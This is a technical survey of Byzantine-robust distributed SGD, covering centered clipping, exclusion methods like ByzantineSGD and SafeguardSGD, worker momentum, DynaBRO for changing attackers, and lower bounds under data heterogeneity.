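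More steps aren't always better. Repeating the calculation on the same messages moves the output to 7.88, then 7.75, and finally 7.67. The good starting point had kept the output closer to 10, but repeated steps erase its influence. From a bad starting point, however, the server needs many steps. If it starts at 100, all five messages are far below that, and the output falls by only 5 per step.

The server computes n distances per step, instead of the roughly n² that Krum needs. If δ is 0, the prescribed radius is infinite, so the rule becomes the plain average and meets the definition exactly. A server that guards against attackers has to choose a finite radius and accept some error even if there are none.

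The table shows how much that choice matters in the skewed training problem by giving the distance from the optimum with many workers. The radius of 12.9 comes from the formula in the proof, assuming that a tenth of the workers are Byzantine and that the starting point has a typical error of ρ.

| Rule | Error without attackers | Largest error with 10% attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | unlimited |
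| Median | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Centered clipping, τ = 2 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Centered clipping, τ = 12.9 | 0.002 | 1.44 |

With a radius of 2, centered clipping is at least as good as the median in both columns. With the radius from the proof, it is almost exact when nobody attacks but about five times worse than the median under the worst attack.

### The guarantee and the experiments

The theorem for centered clipping covers Byzantine shares up to 0.1. After l steps from a starting point v₀,

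$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_l - \bar m\rVert^2 \;\le\; 3\,(9.7\delta)^l\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_0 - \bar m\rVert^2 + 4000\,\delta\rho^2$$

At δ = 0.1, each step reduces the first term by only 3%, so reducing it tenfold takes about 76 steps. The second term is 400ρ², which allows the output to be 20ρ from the honest average. In the skewed problem this is a distance of 24, compared with an actual worst case of 1.44. The second term drops below ρ² only if fewer than one worker in 4,000 is Byzantine.

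Much of the constant comes from handling a bad starting point. The proof divides the workers at random, uses two-thirds of them to find a reasonable starting point and takes one last step with the remaining third. If the typical error of the starting point is at most ρ, a single step is enough, and the proof gives a constant of about 30. Karimireddy and colleagues regard the division as a technicality and did not try to optimise the constants.

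Their experiments used a simpler procedure with far more attackers than the theorem allows. On CIFAR-10, 5 or 11 of 25 workers were Byzantine, and the server normally took one step with a radius of 100. In a separate test without momentum, they varied the radius from 0.1 to 1,000 and the number of steps from one to five, and the final accuracy was very stable.

The results may have been stable because centered clipping is insensitive to its radius, or because the attacks needed little clipping. With a radius of 1,000, the rule equals the plain average unless a message is extremely long, and the plain average had already done better than Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean in Baruch and colleagues' tests. A different experiment gives clearer evidence that clipping works. Four of ten workers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 10⁸, which would wreck an average, and centered clipping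 with a radius of 100 withstood them. Like the other rules, centered clipping needed momentum to withstand attacks hidden in the noise.

### Choosing the starting point and the radius

Later work confirms that the guarantee depends on both choices. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) describes centered clipping as robust when the starting point is close to the honest mean and the radius is suitable. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) adapts the theorem to messages that aren't random, again for a properly chosen radius. Its constant is 8000 instead of 4000, but the bound is essentially no weaker, because it uses the squared distance from the average, while the original uses the squared distance between two independent messages, which is twice as large on average.

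The right radius is hard to choose because it depends on ρ, which the server doesn't know and which changes during training. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi acknowledged this in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) and called choosing the radius automatically an important open question.

A very large radius gives the plain average, which offers no protection. For a very small radius, *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) states that the rule becomes the geometric median, while Gaucher and colleagues write that it returns the starting point. Both are correct, depending on how many steps the server runs. With a fixed number of steps, a tiny radius hardly lets the output move. If the server repeats the steps until the output settles, the result is the geometric median, with the errors described above.

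Gaucher and colleagues propose a version in which the server sets the radius at each step. It ranks the messages by their distance from the current guess and uses the 2f-th largest distance. It then divides the sum of the clipped deviations by n − f instead of n. In the five-worker example with a starting point of 100, the first radius is 96, and three steps bring the guess to 6.3. With a fixed radius of 5, the guess would still be at 85 after three steps.

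After enough steps, the squared error is at most 2f/(n − 3f) times the mean squared distance of the honest messages from their average, plus an arbitrarily small amount. This factor is zero without attackers and 0.29 with 2 attackers among 20 workers, compared with 800 in the theorem for the original rule. The server must be given f but not ρ. The guarantee requires more than three times as many workers as attackers, and the bound is smaller than the mean squared distance only if there are more than five times as many. Like the median, this rule does not use information about which worker sent which message, so the lower bound over many rounds still applies.

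## Detection and momentum over many rounds, 2018 to 2021

A shift that is hard to see in one round becomes obvious if the server tracks each worker over many rounds. Suppose honest gradients have a standard deviation of σ in some parameter, and a malicious worker adds 0.3σ to the true value in every round. If the server averages each worker's messages over T rounds, an honest worker's noise shrinks to σ/√T, but the shift stays at 0.3σ. After 100 rounds the noise is 0.1σ, so the shift is three standard deviations, and after 1,000 rounds it is more than nine.

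The server can do this without knowing the true gradients. All workers receive the same parameters, so if they also draw their data from the same distribution, the honest workers' averages gather around one value. The server can then compare each worker's average with the majority and exclude workers that drift away. Alternatively, each worker can send an average of its own gradients over many rounds, so that a robust rule receives less noisy messages.

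### Excluding workers by their totals

In 2018, Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proposed an exclusion method for convex losses, which have no local minima besides the global one. The method, ByzantineSGD, starts by trusting all n workers. In round t, the server looks at three quantities for each worker i: its current gradient $g_{t,i}$ and the two running totals

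$$B_i=\sum_{k=1}^{t} g_{k,i}\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_i=\sum_{k=1}^{t}\langle g_{k,i},\,x_k-x_1\rangle$$

It permanently removes a worker if any of the three is too far from a value typical of the majority, then takes a step using the remaining workers' gradients.

| Quantity | Largest permitted distance |
|---|---|
| Current gradient | $4V$ |
| $B_i$ | $4V\sqrt{T\ln(16nT/p)}$ |
| $A_i$ | $4DV\sqrt{T\ln(16nT/p)}$ |

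Here V is the largest possible distance between an honest gradient and the true one, D is the farthest the parameters can move from their starting point, and p is the accepted probability of failure.

The test on single gradients catches large outliers, and the test on B catches workers that keep pushing in one direction. An attacker could get past both by pushing the parameter right whenever it is to the right of its starting point, and left whenever it is to the left. These pushes always drive the parameter away from its starting point, so they add up in A even though they cancel in B.

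The limits for A and B grow with √T, as the accumulated noise from an honest worker does, while the accumulated effect of a constant shift grows with T. With 25 workers, 10,000 rounds and p = 1%, the limit for B is about 1,780V. A worker that adds 0.3V per round exceeds it after about 5,900 rounds. To stay within the limit for the whole run, the worker must keep its average shift below about 0.18V per round. In a run four times as long, the maximum average shift is about half that.

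Detection takes much longer here than the 100 rounds in the opening example because the server has to avoid false alarms. Under Gaussian noise, an honest worker is more than three standard deviations off in 0.27% of checks. If the server used that threshold, checking 25 honest workers once would wrongly flag at least one of them about 6.5% of the time, and a false alarm would be almost certain after 100 independent checks of the group. The logarithm in the limits accounts for the number of workers and rounds, so Alistarh and colleagues can prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, the server never removes an honest worker.

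Some Byzantine workers may also remain, but only if they do little harm. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss at the average of the parameters exceeds its minimum by at most

$$\frac{LD^2}{T}+\frac{DV}{\sqrt{nT}}+\frac{\delta DV}{\sqrt T}$$

Every term goes to zero as training continues, so no permanent error remains. The last term is the error that the attackers add. With 5 attackers among 25 workers, it equals the middle term, which is present even without an attack. Alistarh and colleagues also prove that no method can reduce the last term by more than a constant factor.

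### The same idea for neural networks

Although the loss of a neural network isn't convex, Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) tested ByzantineSGD on an image classifier in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They found a simple attack that could make the algorithm label most honest workers as Byzantine, diverge or settle on a very poor model.

Their method, SafeguardSGD, drops the quantity A and sums each worker's gradients over two windows of different lengths. Each sum resets to zero at the end of its window. The server looks for a worker whose sum is close to those of more than half of all workers, and removes every worker whose sum is too far from that worker's in either window. The permitted distance grows with the square root of the window's length.

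One window is enough to reach a point where the gradient is close to zero, but that point could be a saddle, from which the loss still falls in some direction. The server adds a little random noise to its steps to avoid stopping there, and proving that the parameters leave the saddle requires a second, longer window. In the experiments, a version with a single window did nearly as well.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them Byzantine. Training on the honest workers alone gave 91.7% accuracy. The table shows accuracy under attack, in per cent. Krum faced only three attackers because it can't tolerate four among ten. The Zeno rule checks each message against a small sample of data held by the server.

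| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Geometric median | Krum | Zeno |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 0.3 standard deviations | 91.8 | 22.0 | 22.4 | 33.4 |
| Negative gradient | 92.1 | 59.7 | 70.9 | 22.4 |
| Flipped labels | 92.4 | 83.1 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Gradients 1,000 rounds old | 91.4 | 74.4 | 79.3 | 77.3 |
| −0.6 times the gradient | 89.3 | 23.1 | 28.7 | 74.5 |
| −0.7 times the gradient | 92.1 | 20.0 | 24.5 | 33.4 |

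The first row shows the attack of Baruch and colleagues. SafeguardSGD caught all four attackers in this row and the next. It caught none of those that flipped labels or sent old gradients, but their updates did no damage once the server averaged them with honest ones. Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed the last two attacks against their own method, SafeguardSGD. At −0.6 the server did not notice the attackers, who lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. At −0.7 it sometimes caught them.

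The comparison doesn't include the plain average, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from exclusion. When six gradients are honest and four equal −0.6 times the honest average, the plain average of all ten is 0.36 times the honest average, so it still points in the right direction. The plain average had also done better than the robust rules against Baruch and colleagues' attack in their own tests.

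### When exclusion hits honest workers

Both guarantees require that the noise in honest gradients never exceed a limit V. Karimireddy and colleagues object that this rules out even Gaussian noise. The objection overstates the restriction on SafeguardSGD, because Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that their results also hold, up to logarithmic factors, if large errors are as rare as in a Gaussian distribution. But the theory does not cover skewed noise with a long tail, such as the density 3z⁻⁴ from the earlier training problem. With such noise, one very large honest gradient can be enough to push a worker over the limit.

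The operator also has to choose the limits. Setting them too high can let attackers go undetected, and setting them too low removes honest workers. Allen-Zhu and colleagues automated the choice in their experiments, but their method required first running the training task on an honest worker, and an operator may not know which workers are honest.

An honest worker with unusual data is also at risk. Its gradients differ from the others' by a roughly constant amount, which adds up over many rounds just like a malicious shift. Neither theory covers this case, because both assume that all workers draw from the same distribution.

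SafeguardSGD can limit the damage by readmitting all workers at regular intervals. A wrongly excluded honest worker then misses only part of the training run, and a device with a temporary fault can return after it recovers. Attackers return too, and the server has to catch them again. Karimireddy and colleagues object that the results are sensitive to the length of the interval.

### Momentum at the workers

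Worker momentum avoids the decision about whom to exclude. Each honest worker keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that instead of the latest gradient:

$$m_{t,i}=(1-\beta)\,g_{t,i}+\beta\,m_{t-1,i}$$

The server then applies a robust rule to these averages. A gradient that is k rounds old has weight (1 − β)βᵏ, so with β = 0.9 the newest gradient has weight 0.1, the one before it 0.09 and the next 0.081.

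The noise in different rounds is uncorrelated, so the variance of the average is the sum of the squared weights times σ²:

$$\sigma^2(1-\beta)^2\left(1+\beta^2+\beta^4+\dots\right)=\sigma^2\,\frac{(1-\beta)^2}{1-\beta^2}=\sigma^2\,\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}$$

The factor is 1/19 for β = 0.9 and 1/199 for β = 0.99. Momentum therefore reduces noise as much as batches 19 or 199 times as large would, without requiring the worker to compute more gradients per round. The worker also stores only one extra vector the size of a gradient, while SAGA stores one for every data point.

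Momentum doesn't shrink a constant malicious shift, because its weights add up to 1. With β = 0.99, the standard deviation of an honest message falls from σ to 0.071σ, so a shift of 0.3σ becomes 4.2 standard deviations. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to make the shift about 14 times smaller.

Momentum's drawback is that the average lags behind the current gradient. The gradients in it have a mean age of β/(1 − β) rounds, which is 9 rounds for β = 0.9 and 99 for β = 0.99, and workers computed them at parameters the server has since changed. The server must therefore take small steps. But if all workers have the same data distribution and take part in every round, they all lag by the same amount on average. The lag then shifts the honest messages together without spreading them out, so it gives attackers no extra room to hide among them.

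### Why the server can't average afterwards

Ordinary training usually applies momentum at the server, after aggregation. Averaging over workers and then over rounds gives the same result as the reverse, but the order matters when the server takes a median instead of a plain average. Suppose three honest workers take turns sending 3 while the other two send 0. The true average is 1, but the median is 0 in every round, and averaging zeros over time still gives 0. If each worker first averages its own messages over three rounds, all three send 1, and the median equals the true average.

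Under Gaussian noise, attackers who make up a fifth of the workers can shift the median by up to 0.32σ. If they push in the same direction every round, momentum at the server does not reduce the shift. Momentum at the workers with β = 0.99 reduces the spread of honest updates before the server takes the median, so the largest shift is only 0.023σ.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues were the first to propose worker momentum as a defense against Byzantine workers. They analysed its effect on the variance-norm ratio. Let $\bar g_u$ be the true gradient in round u and σ²ᵤ the sampling noise in that round. The ratio for a message with momentum is

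$$\frac{\sum_{u}\beta^{2(t-u)}\,\sigma_u^2}{\sum_{u}\beta^{2(t-u)}\left(\lVert \bar g_u\rVert^2+s_u\right)},\qquad s_u=2\sum_{v<u}\beta^{\,u-v}\,\langle \bar g_u,\bar g_v\rangle$$

The quantity s measures how straight the training path is. It is large if successive true gradients point the same way and negative if they point in opposite directions. Three simple paths, in which the noise and the length of the true gradient stay constant, show how much straightness matters after many rounds.

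| Successive true gradients | Ratio with β = 0.9 | Ratio with β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 19 times smaller | 199 times smaller |
| All perpendicular to each other | unchanged | unchanged |
| Alternating in sign | 19 times larger | 199 times larger |

Momentum always reduces the noise, but on a winding path it reduces the true gradient too. When training keeps overshooting a minimum, for example, the gradients alternate in direction and nearly cancel in the average, so the ratio gets worse. In the experiments of El-Mhamdi and colleagues, s was positive and rising for the first dozen or so steps, then fluctuated between positive and negative values. If momentum has already brought the ratio well below that of a fresh gradient, the ratio stays lower even after s turns negative, as long as s isn't too negative.

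Smaller steps make the path straighter because the gradient changes less from one round to the next. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore recommend using the highest β and the smallest step size that don't harm training when there is no attack. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the ratio fell visibly when they cut the step size tenfold halfway through.

### Accuracy gains with worker momentum

The 400 attacked runs that El-Mhamdi and colleagues used to check Krum's noise condition also compared momentum at the server with momentum at the workers. They used β = 0.9 for MNIST and 0.99 for CIFAR-10. The gain from moving momentum to the workers depended strongly on the setting:

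- On MNIST with 12 attackers among 51 workers, the attack of Baruch and colleagues lowered the best accuracy by about 15% when the server applied momentum, compared with the 1% already mentioned for Bulyan with worker momentum.
- In another MNIST setting, under the same attack, the gain was only about 5%, the smallest they report.
- On CIFAR-10, the coordinate-wise median gained about 50% against Baruch and colleagues' attack with 5 attackers among 25 workers.
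- Against the attack of Xie and colleagues with 11 attackers among 25, the median clearly improved, but Krum did not show the consistent gain found elsewhere.

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* later confirmed that worker momentum helps across a wider range of attacks and aggregation rules.

### A guarantee without a permanent error

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that worker momentum lets training converge under attack. Their proof uses the absolute size of the noise instead of the variance-norm ratio, so it does not require a noise condition that fails near an optimum.

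It starts from their definition of a robust rule, whose squared error is at most cδρ², where ρ² limits the squared distance between honest messages. With momentum, ρ² is roughly proportional to (1 − β)σ². The error therefore vanishes if β approaches 1, but the lag grows at the same time. To control the lag, the theorem ties the two settings together by choosing 1 − β = 8Lγ, where γ is the step size. The average squared gradient over T rounds is then of order

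$$\frac{F(x_0)-F^*}{\gamma T}+L\gamma\sigma^2\left(\frac1n+c\,\delta\right)$$

where F* is the lowest possible loss. Large steps reduce the first term and small steps the second. The best compromise is a step size proportional to 1/√T, which gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\,\lVert\nabla F(x_{t-1})\rVert^2\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1n+\delta\right)}$$

leaving out c, L and the initial loss. Without attackers this is the best possible order. With 5 attackers among 25 workers, 1/n + δ is 0.24 instead of 0.04, so training needs about six times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy. If the Byzantine share stays the same, adding workers reduces only the first of the two terms.

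The constant c can make the guarantee much weaker. Its published value for centered clipping is 4,000. If a tenth of 25 workers were Byzantine, cδ would be 400, and the bound would require about 10,000 times as many rounds as without attackers. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* also criticises the result for covering only Byzantine shares below 1/9.7, or about 10%. This limit comes from centered clipping, but the momentum theorem applies to any rule that meets the definition, including rules with a smaller c or a higher limit.

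The guarantees of ByzantineSGD and SafeguardSGD depend on δ² instead of δ because their stricter noise assumption rules out rare, large errors. If only the variance is limited, honest workers can occasionally send values as large as σ/√δ, and attackers who imitate them shift the average by √δ·σ. If no honest error can exceed V, the same imitation can shift the average by at most about δV. With 5 attackers among 25 workers, δ² + 1/n is 0.08, compared with δ + 1/n = 0.24 for momentum.

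### How memory separates the two explanations

The lower bound for methods that ignore who sent which message doesn't apply here, because shuffling the senders would mix up the running averages. In the earlier example, a fifth of the messages had the value 2.5σ and the rest 0, either because of honest noise or because a fifth of the workers were attackers.

The workers' running averages differ between the two cases. If every worker is honest, each average approaches 0.5σ, with a standard deviation of 0.071σ when β = 0.99. If a fifth of the workers are attackers, 80% of the averages are 0 and 20% are 2.5σ. The median of the averages is about 0.5σ in the first case and 0 in the second, which is correct in both. The median of the raw messages would be 0 in both cases.

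Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20 and 25 workers, using batches of 32 images. Five workers were Byzantine in most tests, and 11 were in the tests of Xie and colleagues' attack. The attackers used the two attacks from 2019, flipped labels, or flipped the bits of their messages. The aggregation rules were the two medians, the trimmed mean, Krum and centered clipping.

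Momentum generally improved all five rules, most clearly against the 2019 attacks, and higher values of β made training more stable. Centered clipping did best in almost every test and nearly matched training without attackers under both 2019 attacks. However, Karimireddy and colleagues say only that they ran each experiment at least twice, so small differences between rules mean little.

The clipping radius must also suit the form of momentum used. Many implementations compute $m_t = g_t + \beta m_{t-1}$, without the factor 1 − β, which makes messages 10 times longer at β = 0.9 and 100 times longer at β = 0.99. A radius that suits one form would clip far too much or far too little in the other. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore multiply the radius by 1 − β when the momentum includes that factor.

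### A faster rate by removing the lag

Karimireddy and colleagues also combined robust aggregation with momentum-based variance reduction, a method from 2019. Each worker computes the gradient of the same batch at both the new and the previous parameters, and uses the difference to update its old average:

$$m_{t,i}=g_i(x_t)+\beta\left(m_{t-1,i}-g_i(x_{t-1})\right)$$

Ordinary momentum carries old gradients forward unchanged. Here the worker corrects them for the change in parameters, so the average no longer lags systematically. β can then be much closer to 1 for the same step size. The average squared gradient falls at the order

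$$\left(\frac{L\sigma\sqrt{c\,\delta+1/n}}{T}\right)^{2/3}$$

Reducing the squared gradient by a factor of 100 takes 10,000 times as many rounds under the old rate, but 1,000 times as many with the correction. Each round then requires computing two gradients per data point instead of one, and the gradient of each individual batch, not just the true gradient, must change at a limited rate. The method needs no full gradients, unlike Byz-VR-MARINA, which uses the same kind of difference.

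Later methods still build on worker momentum. Li and colleagues' compressed method applies momentum twice. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) applies a robust rule to the workers' running averages before using them in Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises the update matrices.

### Attackers that change between rounds

Memory helps only if a worker's past behavior helps predict its next message. Suppose an attacker takes over a different five of 25 devices each round and feeds a malicious gradient into their running averages. After three rounds, 15 of the 25 averages contain a malicious gradient, although only five workers were Byzantine at any time. Each gradient enters with a weight of only 1 − β, but the attacker can make it as large as it likes. With β = 0.99, the gradient's influence takes 69 rounds to halve.

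Such changes can occur without a clever attacker. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, mention intermittent hardware faults, software updates that open or close a security hole, and volunteers' computers that fail regularly. They also construct an attack against worker momentum. It changes which workers are Byzantine in only about √T of the T rounds, but times the changes so that all the running averages drift at once.

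Methods with longer memories are more vulnerable. Dorfman and colleagues compare how long a history different methods use. The last column omits constants and, for momentum, logarithmic factors.

| Method | Order of history | For T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ByzantineSGD | T | 10,000 rounds |
| SafeguardSGD | T^(5/8) | 316 rounds |
| Worker momentum | √T | 100 rounds |
| DynaBRO | log T | 13 gradients, within one round |

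SafeguardSGD tolerates some changes in which workers are malicious if it readmits all workers at the end of each long window. In an experiment with resets every six passes over the data, it kept its accuracy under Baruch and colleagues' attack. But an attacker has no reason to wait for a reset, and changes within a window can still defeat the method.

DynaBRO, the method of Dorfman and colleagues, replaces memory of earlier rounds with extra gradients in the current one. A simple version of this idea would use a very large batch in every round. To match the convergence rate of momentum, the batch size would have to grow in proportion to T, so 10,000 rounds would take on the order of 100 million gradients per worker. DynaBRO needs only about 130,000, because it uses large batches rarely:

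1. The server draws a random number J, which is 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, 3 with probability ⅛ and so on.
2. Each worker computes 2ᴶ gradients at the current parameters. It sends the first gradient, the average of the first half and the average of all of them.
3. The server applies a robust rule to each of the three groups of messages. Call the results a₀, a₁ and a₂.
4. It takes a step along a₀ + 2ᴶ(a₂ − a₁), or along a₀ alone if 2ᴶ is greater than T.

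The factor 2ᴶ offsets the small probability of drawing a large J. On average, the terms for successive batch sizes cancel except for the largest, so the expected step is the same as if the server had used the largest batch every time. For 10,000 rounds, the largest batch has 8,192 gradients, but a round uses only about 13 on average, because each of the 13 possible batch sizes contributes one gradient to the average. The variance of the step remains moderate because a₂ and a₁ are close when the batches are large.

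DynaBRO carries nothing over from one round to the next, so changes in the attackers between rounds don't affect it. This is consistent with Karimireddy and colleagues' proof that no algorithm can converge if the attackers change every round. Their proof concerns workers that contribute one equally noisy gradient per round, whereas DynaBRO sometimes gets thousands of gradients from a worker before the attackers change.

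DynaBRO is vulnerable when the attackers change in the middle of a round, because a single malicious gradient can spoil a worker's average over a large batch, and the server then multiplies the error by 2ᴶ. It checks whether honest noise could explain the difference between a₂ and a₁, and uses only a₀ if it couldn't. With this check, DynaBRO matches the convergence rate for fixed attackers, up to logarithmic factors, as long as such changes occur in at most about √T rounds. If they occur in a constant share of rounds, the bound no longer goes to zero. Like the exclusion methods, the check requires a known limit V on honest noise.

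### Tests with changing attackers

Dorfman and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with 17 workers, eight of them Byzantine, and chose a new random set of attackers every K rounds. All methods used the same total number of gradients. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed at K = 100, while momentum with β = 0.9 still did well at K = 20. This fits a memory of about 1/(1 − β) rounds, which is 100 rounds for β = 0.99 and 10 for β = 0.9. DynaBRO's accuracy stayed stable for every K from 5 upwards.

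A second test used CIFAR-10 and 25 workers. In each round, each worker had a small probability of turning Byzantine, after which it stayed Byzantine for a fixed number of rounds. When the probability was 1% and the duration 10 rounds, about 9% of workers were Byzantine on average, and momentum with β = 0.9 slightly outperformed DynaBRO. DynaBRO was clearly better when the duration rose to 50 rounds or the probability to 5%. In both cases about a third of the workers were Byzantine on average, and in some rounds they were the majority, a case no theorem here covers. Momentum may be the better choice when changes are frequent but attackers are few.

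These experiments left out the method's check for changes within a round. The theory assumes that all workers have the same data distribution, and Dorfman and colleagues write that applying DynaBRO directly to workers with different data gives suboptimal bounds. The occasional huge batches could also be a problem in practice, since every device would have to compute thousands of gradients before the server could take its next step.

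### Workers that take part only occasionally

In federated learning, the server usually contacts only some of the devices in each round. This weakens worker momentum even if the same devices are Byzantine throughout. A phone that takes part once every 100 rounds needs 1,000 rounds to collect ten gradients, and it computes them at very different parameters. Other phones take part in different rounds, so their averages lag by different amounts. This widens the spread of honest messages and makes malicious ones harder to detect. Comparing total gradients has the same problem, because two honest workers that took part in different rounds have different totals even without noise.

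Attackers can also make up half or more of the devices in a round by chance. If a fifth of a large pool of devices are Byzantine and the server picks ten at random each round, at least half of the ten are Byzantine in about 3% of rounds, or about 33 rounds in 1,000. A robust rule has no guarantee in those rounds. Picking more devices per round makes them rarer.

Deepesh Data and Suhas Diggavi proved convergence in this setting in 2021, but with a permanent error proportional to the gradient noise. In 2023, Grigory Malinovsky and colleagues proposed Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, a version of Byz-VR-MARINA that can handle some rounds with a Byzantine majority. Its analysis assumes a finite data set, so, as Dorfman and colleagues point out, it gives no guarantee for the loss on new data.

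## Differences between workers' data, 2020 to 2026

Averaging over many rounds exposes a worker that keeps shifting its gradients in one direction, but no amount of averaging can distinguish it from an honest worker whose unusual data cause the same shift. Suppose most workers have a full gradient of 10 and a sampling noise σ² of 22.5. Worker A is honest, but its data give a full gradient of 13. Worker B is malicious and adds 3 to every gradient it computes. Neither stands out in a single round, because the noise has a standard deviation of 4.7. Worker momentum with β = 0.99 reduces this to 0.34, so the messages of A and B both settle near 13, about nine standard deviations from the other workers' mean.

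Correcting gradients with stored ones has the same limit, since Byrd-SAGA's error under attack vanished only when every honest worker held the same data.

### The error that remains

Allouah and colleagues measure the quality of an aggregation rule by a single number, κ. Take any n messages and any set S of n − f of them, with average $\bar m_S$. A rule with output $\hat m$ is κ-robust if it always satisfies

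$$\lVert \hat m-\bar m_S\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{\kappa}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert m_i-\bar m_S\rVert^2$$

The condition covers every possible S because any n − f of the messages could be the honest ones. Unlike the definition by Karimireddy and colleagues, it must hold for every set of messages, not just on average. With 5 attackers among 25 workers, the proven κ is 2.7 for the trimmed mean, 7.1 for the geometric median and 8 for Krum. The geometric median's κ is the constant C² from the earlier error bound.

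The remaining training error follows from κ. Suppose honest workers send their full gradients, so that there is no sampling noise. The mean squared spread of their messages is then at most ζ², and the squared distance between the server's estimate and the true gradient g is at most κζ². With a step size of 1/L, where L limits how fast the gradient changes, one round gives

$$F(x_{t+1})\;\le\;F(x_t)-\frac{1}{2L}\left(\lVert g\rVert^2-\lVert\hat m-g\rVert^2\right)\;\le\;F(x_t)-\frac{1}{2L}\left(\lVert g\rVert^2-\kappa\zeta^2\right)$$

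The loss must fall as long as ‖g‖² is greater than κζ². Closer to the optimum, attackers may be able to cancel all further progress. Averaged over T rounds, ‖g‖² is at most κζ² plus a term proportional to 1/T.

The theorem of Allouah and colleagues bounds the remaining error by 4κζ² for the model from the round in which the server's gradient estimate had the smallest norm. When workers use random samples and momentum, the bound is 36κζ², and sampling noise affects only how long training takes to reach that level.

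### Why no method avoids it

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose 20 of 25 workers send 0 and 5 send 1. The 20 may be the honest ones, and since they have no spread, the rule must return 0. But the five workers that sent 1 may also be honest, and five of those that sent 0 may be the attackers. The honest average is then 0.25 and the mean squared spread is 0.1875. The rule still returns 0, so its squared error is 0.0625, a third of the mean squared spread, which matches f/(n − 2f) for n = 25 and f = 5.

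The same ambiguity limits training as a whole. Suppose 20 workers always send the gradient x and 5 always send x − z. If the five are attackers, the optimum is at 0. If they are honest and the attackers are among the other 20, it is at z/4. Whatever model the server chooses, the squared gradient is at least z²/64 in one of the two cases. The data difference in the second case is 0.1875z², so this error equals ζ²/12, or in general

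$$\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\,\zeta^2$$

Allouah and colleagues state the bound as order (f/n)ζ² and credit it to Karimireddy, He and Jaggi. It applies to any algorithm that must work for all smooth losses with a data difference of at most ζ² and has no information about which workers are honest. Larger batches, more rounds and a record of each worker's past messages don't help, because the workers in the example use all their data and send the same function of x in both cases. The earlier lower bound rested on sampling noise, and the server could avoid it by keeping such a record.

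The trimmed mean's guarantee has the same order as the lower bound, provided the Byzantine share stays clearly below one half, but the constants are far apart. With 5 attackers among 25 workers, the guarantee is 2.7ζ² and the lower bound is 0.08ζ².

Newer methods still have this error. Li and colleagues compare seven methods that also compress messages, including two of their own from 2026, and all seven leave an error proportional to ζ². The error of their own two methods is of order κζ², without the extra factor of 1/p in Byz-VR-MARINA's error.

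### Differences that grow with the gradient

These results assume that one number ζ² limits the data difference for all possible parameters. Even linear regression can violate this assumption, as Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show with two honest workers that hold one data point each. One worker's gradient is x and the other's is always 0. Their average is x/2 and their mean squared distance from it is x²/4, which has no upper limit. The paper therefore lets the difference grow with the true gradient:

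$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\lVert\nabla F_i-\nabla F\rVert^2\;\le\;G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla F\rVert^2$$

The regression example satisfies this with G = 0 and B = 1. Setting B to 0 gives the older model, with G² in place of ζ².

Under the looser model, attackers can defeat training well before they make up half of the workers. For smooth, strongly convex losses and G > 0, no algorithm can guarantee any limit on the error unless

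$$\frac fn<\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

Below this limit, the excess loss is in the worst case at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$$

With 5 attackers among 25 workers, the fraction in front of G² is ⅓ when B² = 0, ½ when B² = 1 and 1 when B² = 2. There is no guarantee when B² = 3.

In the proof, most workers have nearly flat losses and a few have steep ones. Flat losses hardly affect where the optimum lies, so the steep ones determine it. Two groups have steep losses, one with its minimum at 0 and the other at z, and the server can't tell which group is malicious. With a larger B, the other losses can be flatter and the two minima farther apart.

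For known aggregation rules, the matching guarantee has an error of κG²/(1 − κB²) and a stricter requirement, κB² < 1. With 5 attackers among 25 workers, the trimmed mean's proven κ of 2.7 covers only B² below 0.375, although the lower bound does not rule out B² up to 3. The factor 1 − κB² also appears in the guaranteed speed of convergence, and whether this slowdown is unavoidable is an open question.

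In an experiment on MNIST, ten honest workers each held images of a single digit, and one to nine attackers reversed the sign of their gradients. The server used the trimmed mean, Krum or one of the two medians, each after a mixing step described below. All four rules failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. A limit of one quarter corresponds to B² = 2. The theorem offers an explanation for these failures, which the older limit of one half did not. It concerns the hardest problem of its kind, so it doesn't prove that this task had to fail at one quarter.

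### Resampling and bucketing

The server can reduce the differences between messages by averaging some of them before applying a robust rule. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2020) combined this idea with SAGA in *Byzantine-Robust Variance-Reduced Federated Learning over Distributed Non-i.i.d. Data*. The server produces n new messages from the n it receives. Each new message is the average of s original messages drawn at random, and the server uses no original message more than s times. It then takes the geometric median of the new messages.

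Each malicious message can enter at most s averages, so f attackers can contaminate at most sf of the n new messages. In a numerical example by Peng and colleagues with five honest workers, one attacker and s = 2, the variance of the five honest messages is 8, and that of the four uncontaminated averages is 5. With 25 workers and 5 attackers, the attackers can contaminate up to 10 of the 25 new messages when s = 2, and up to 15, a majority, when s = 3.

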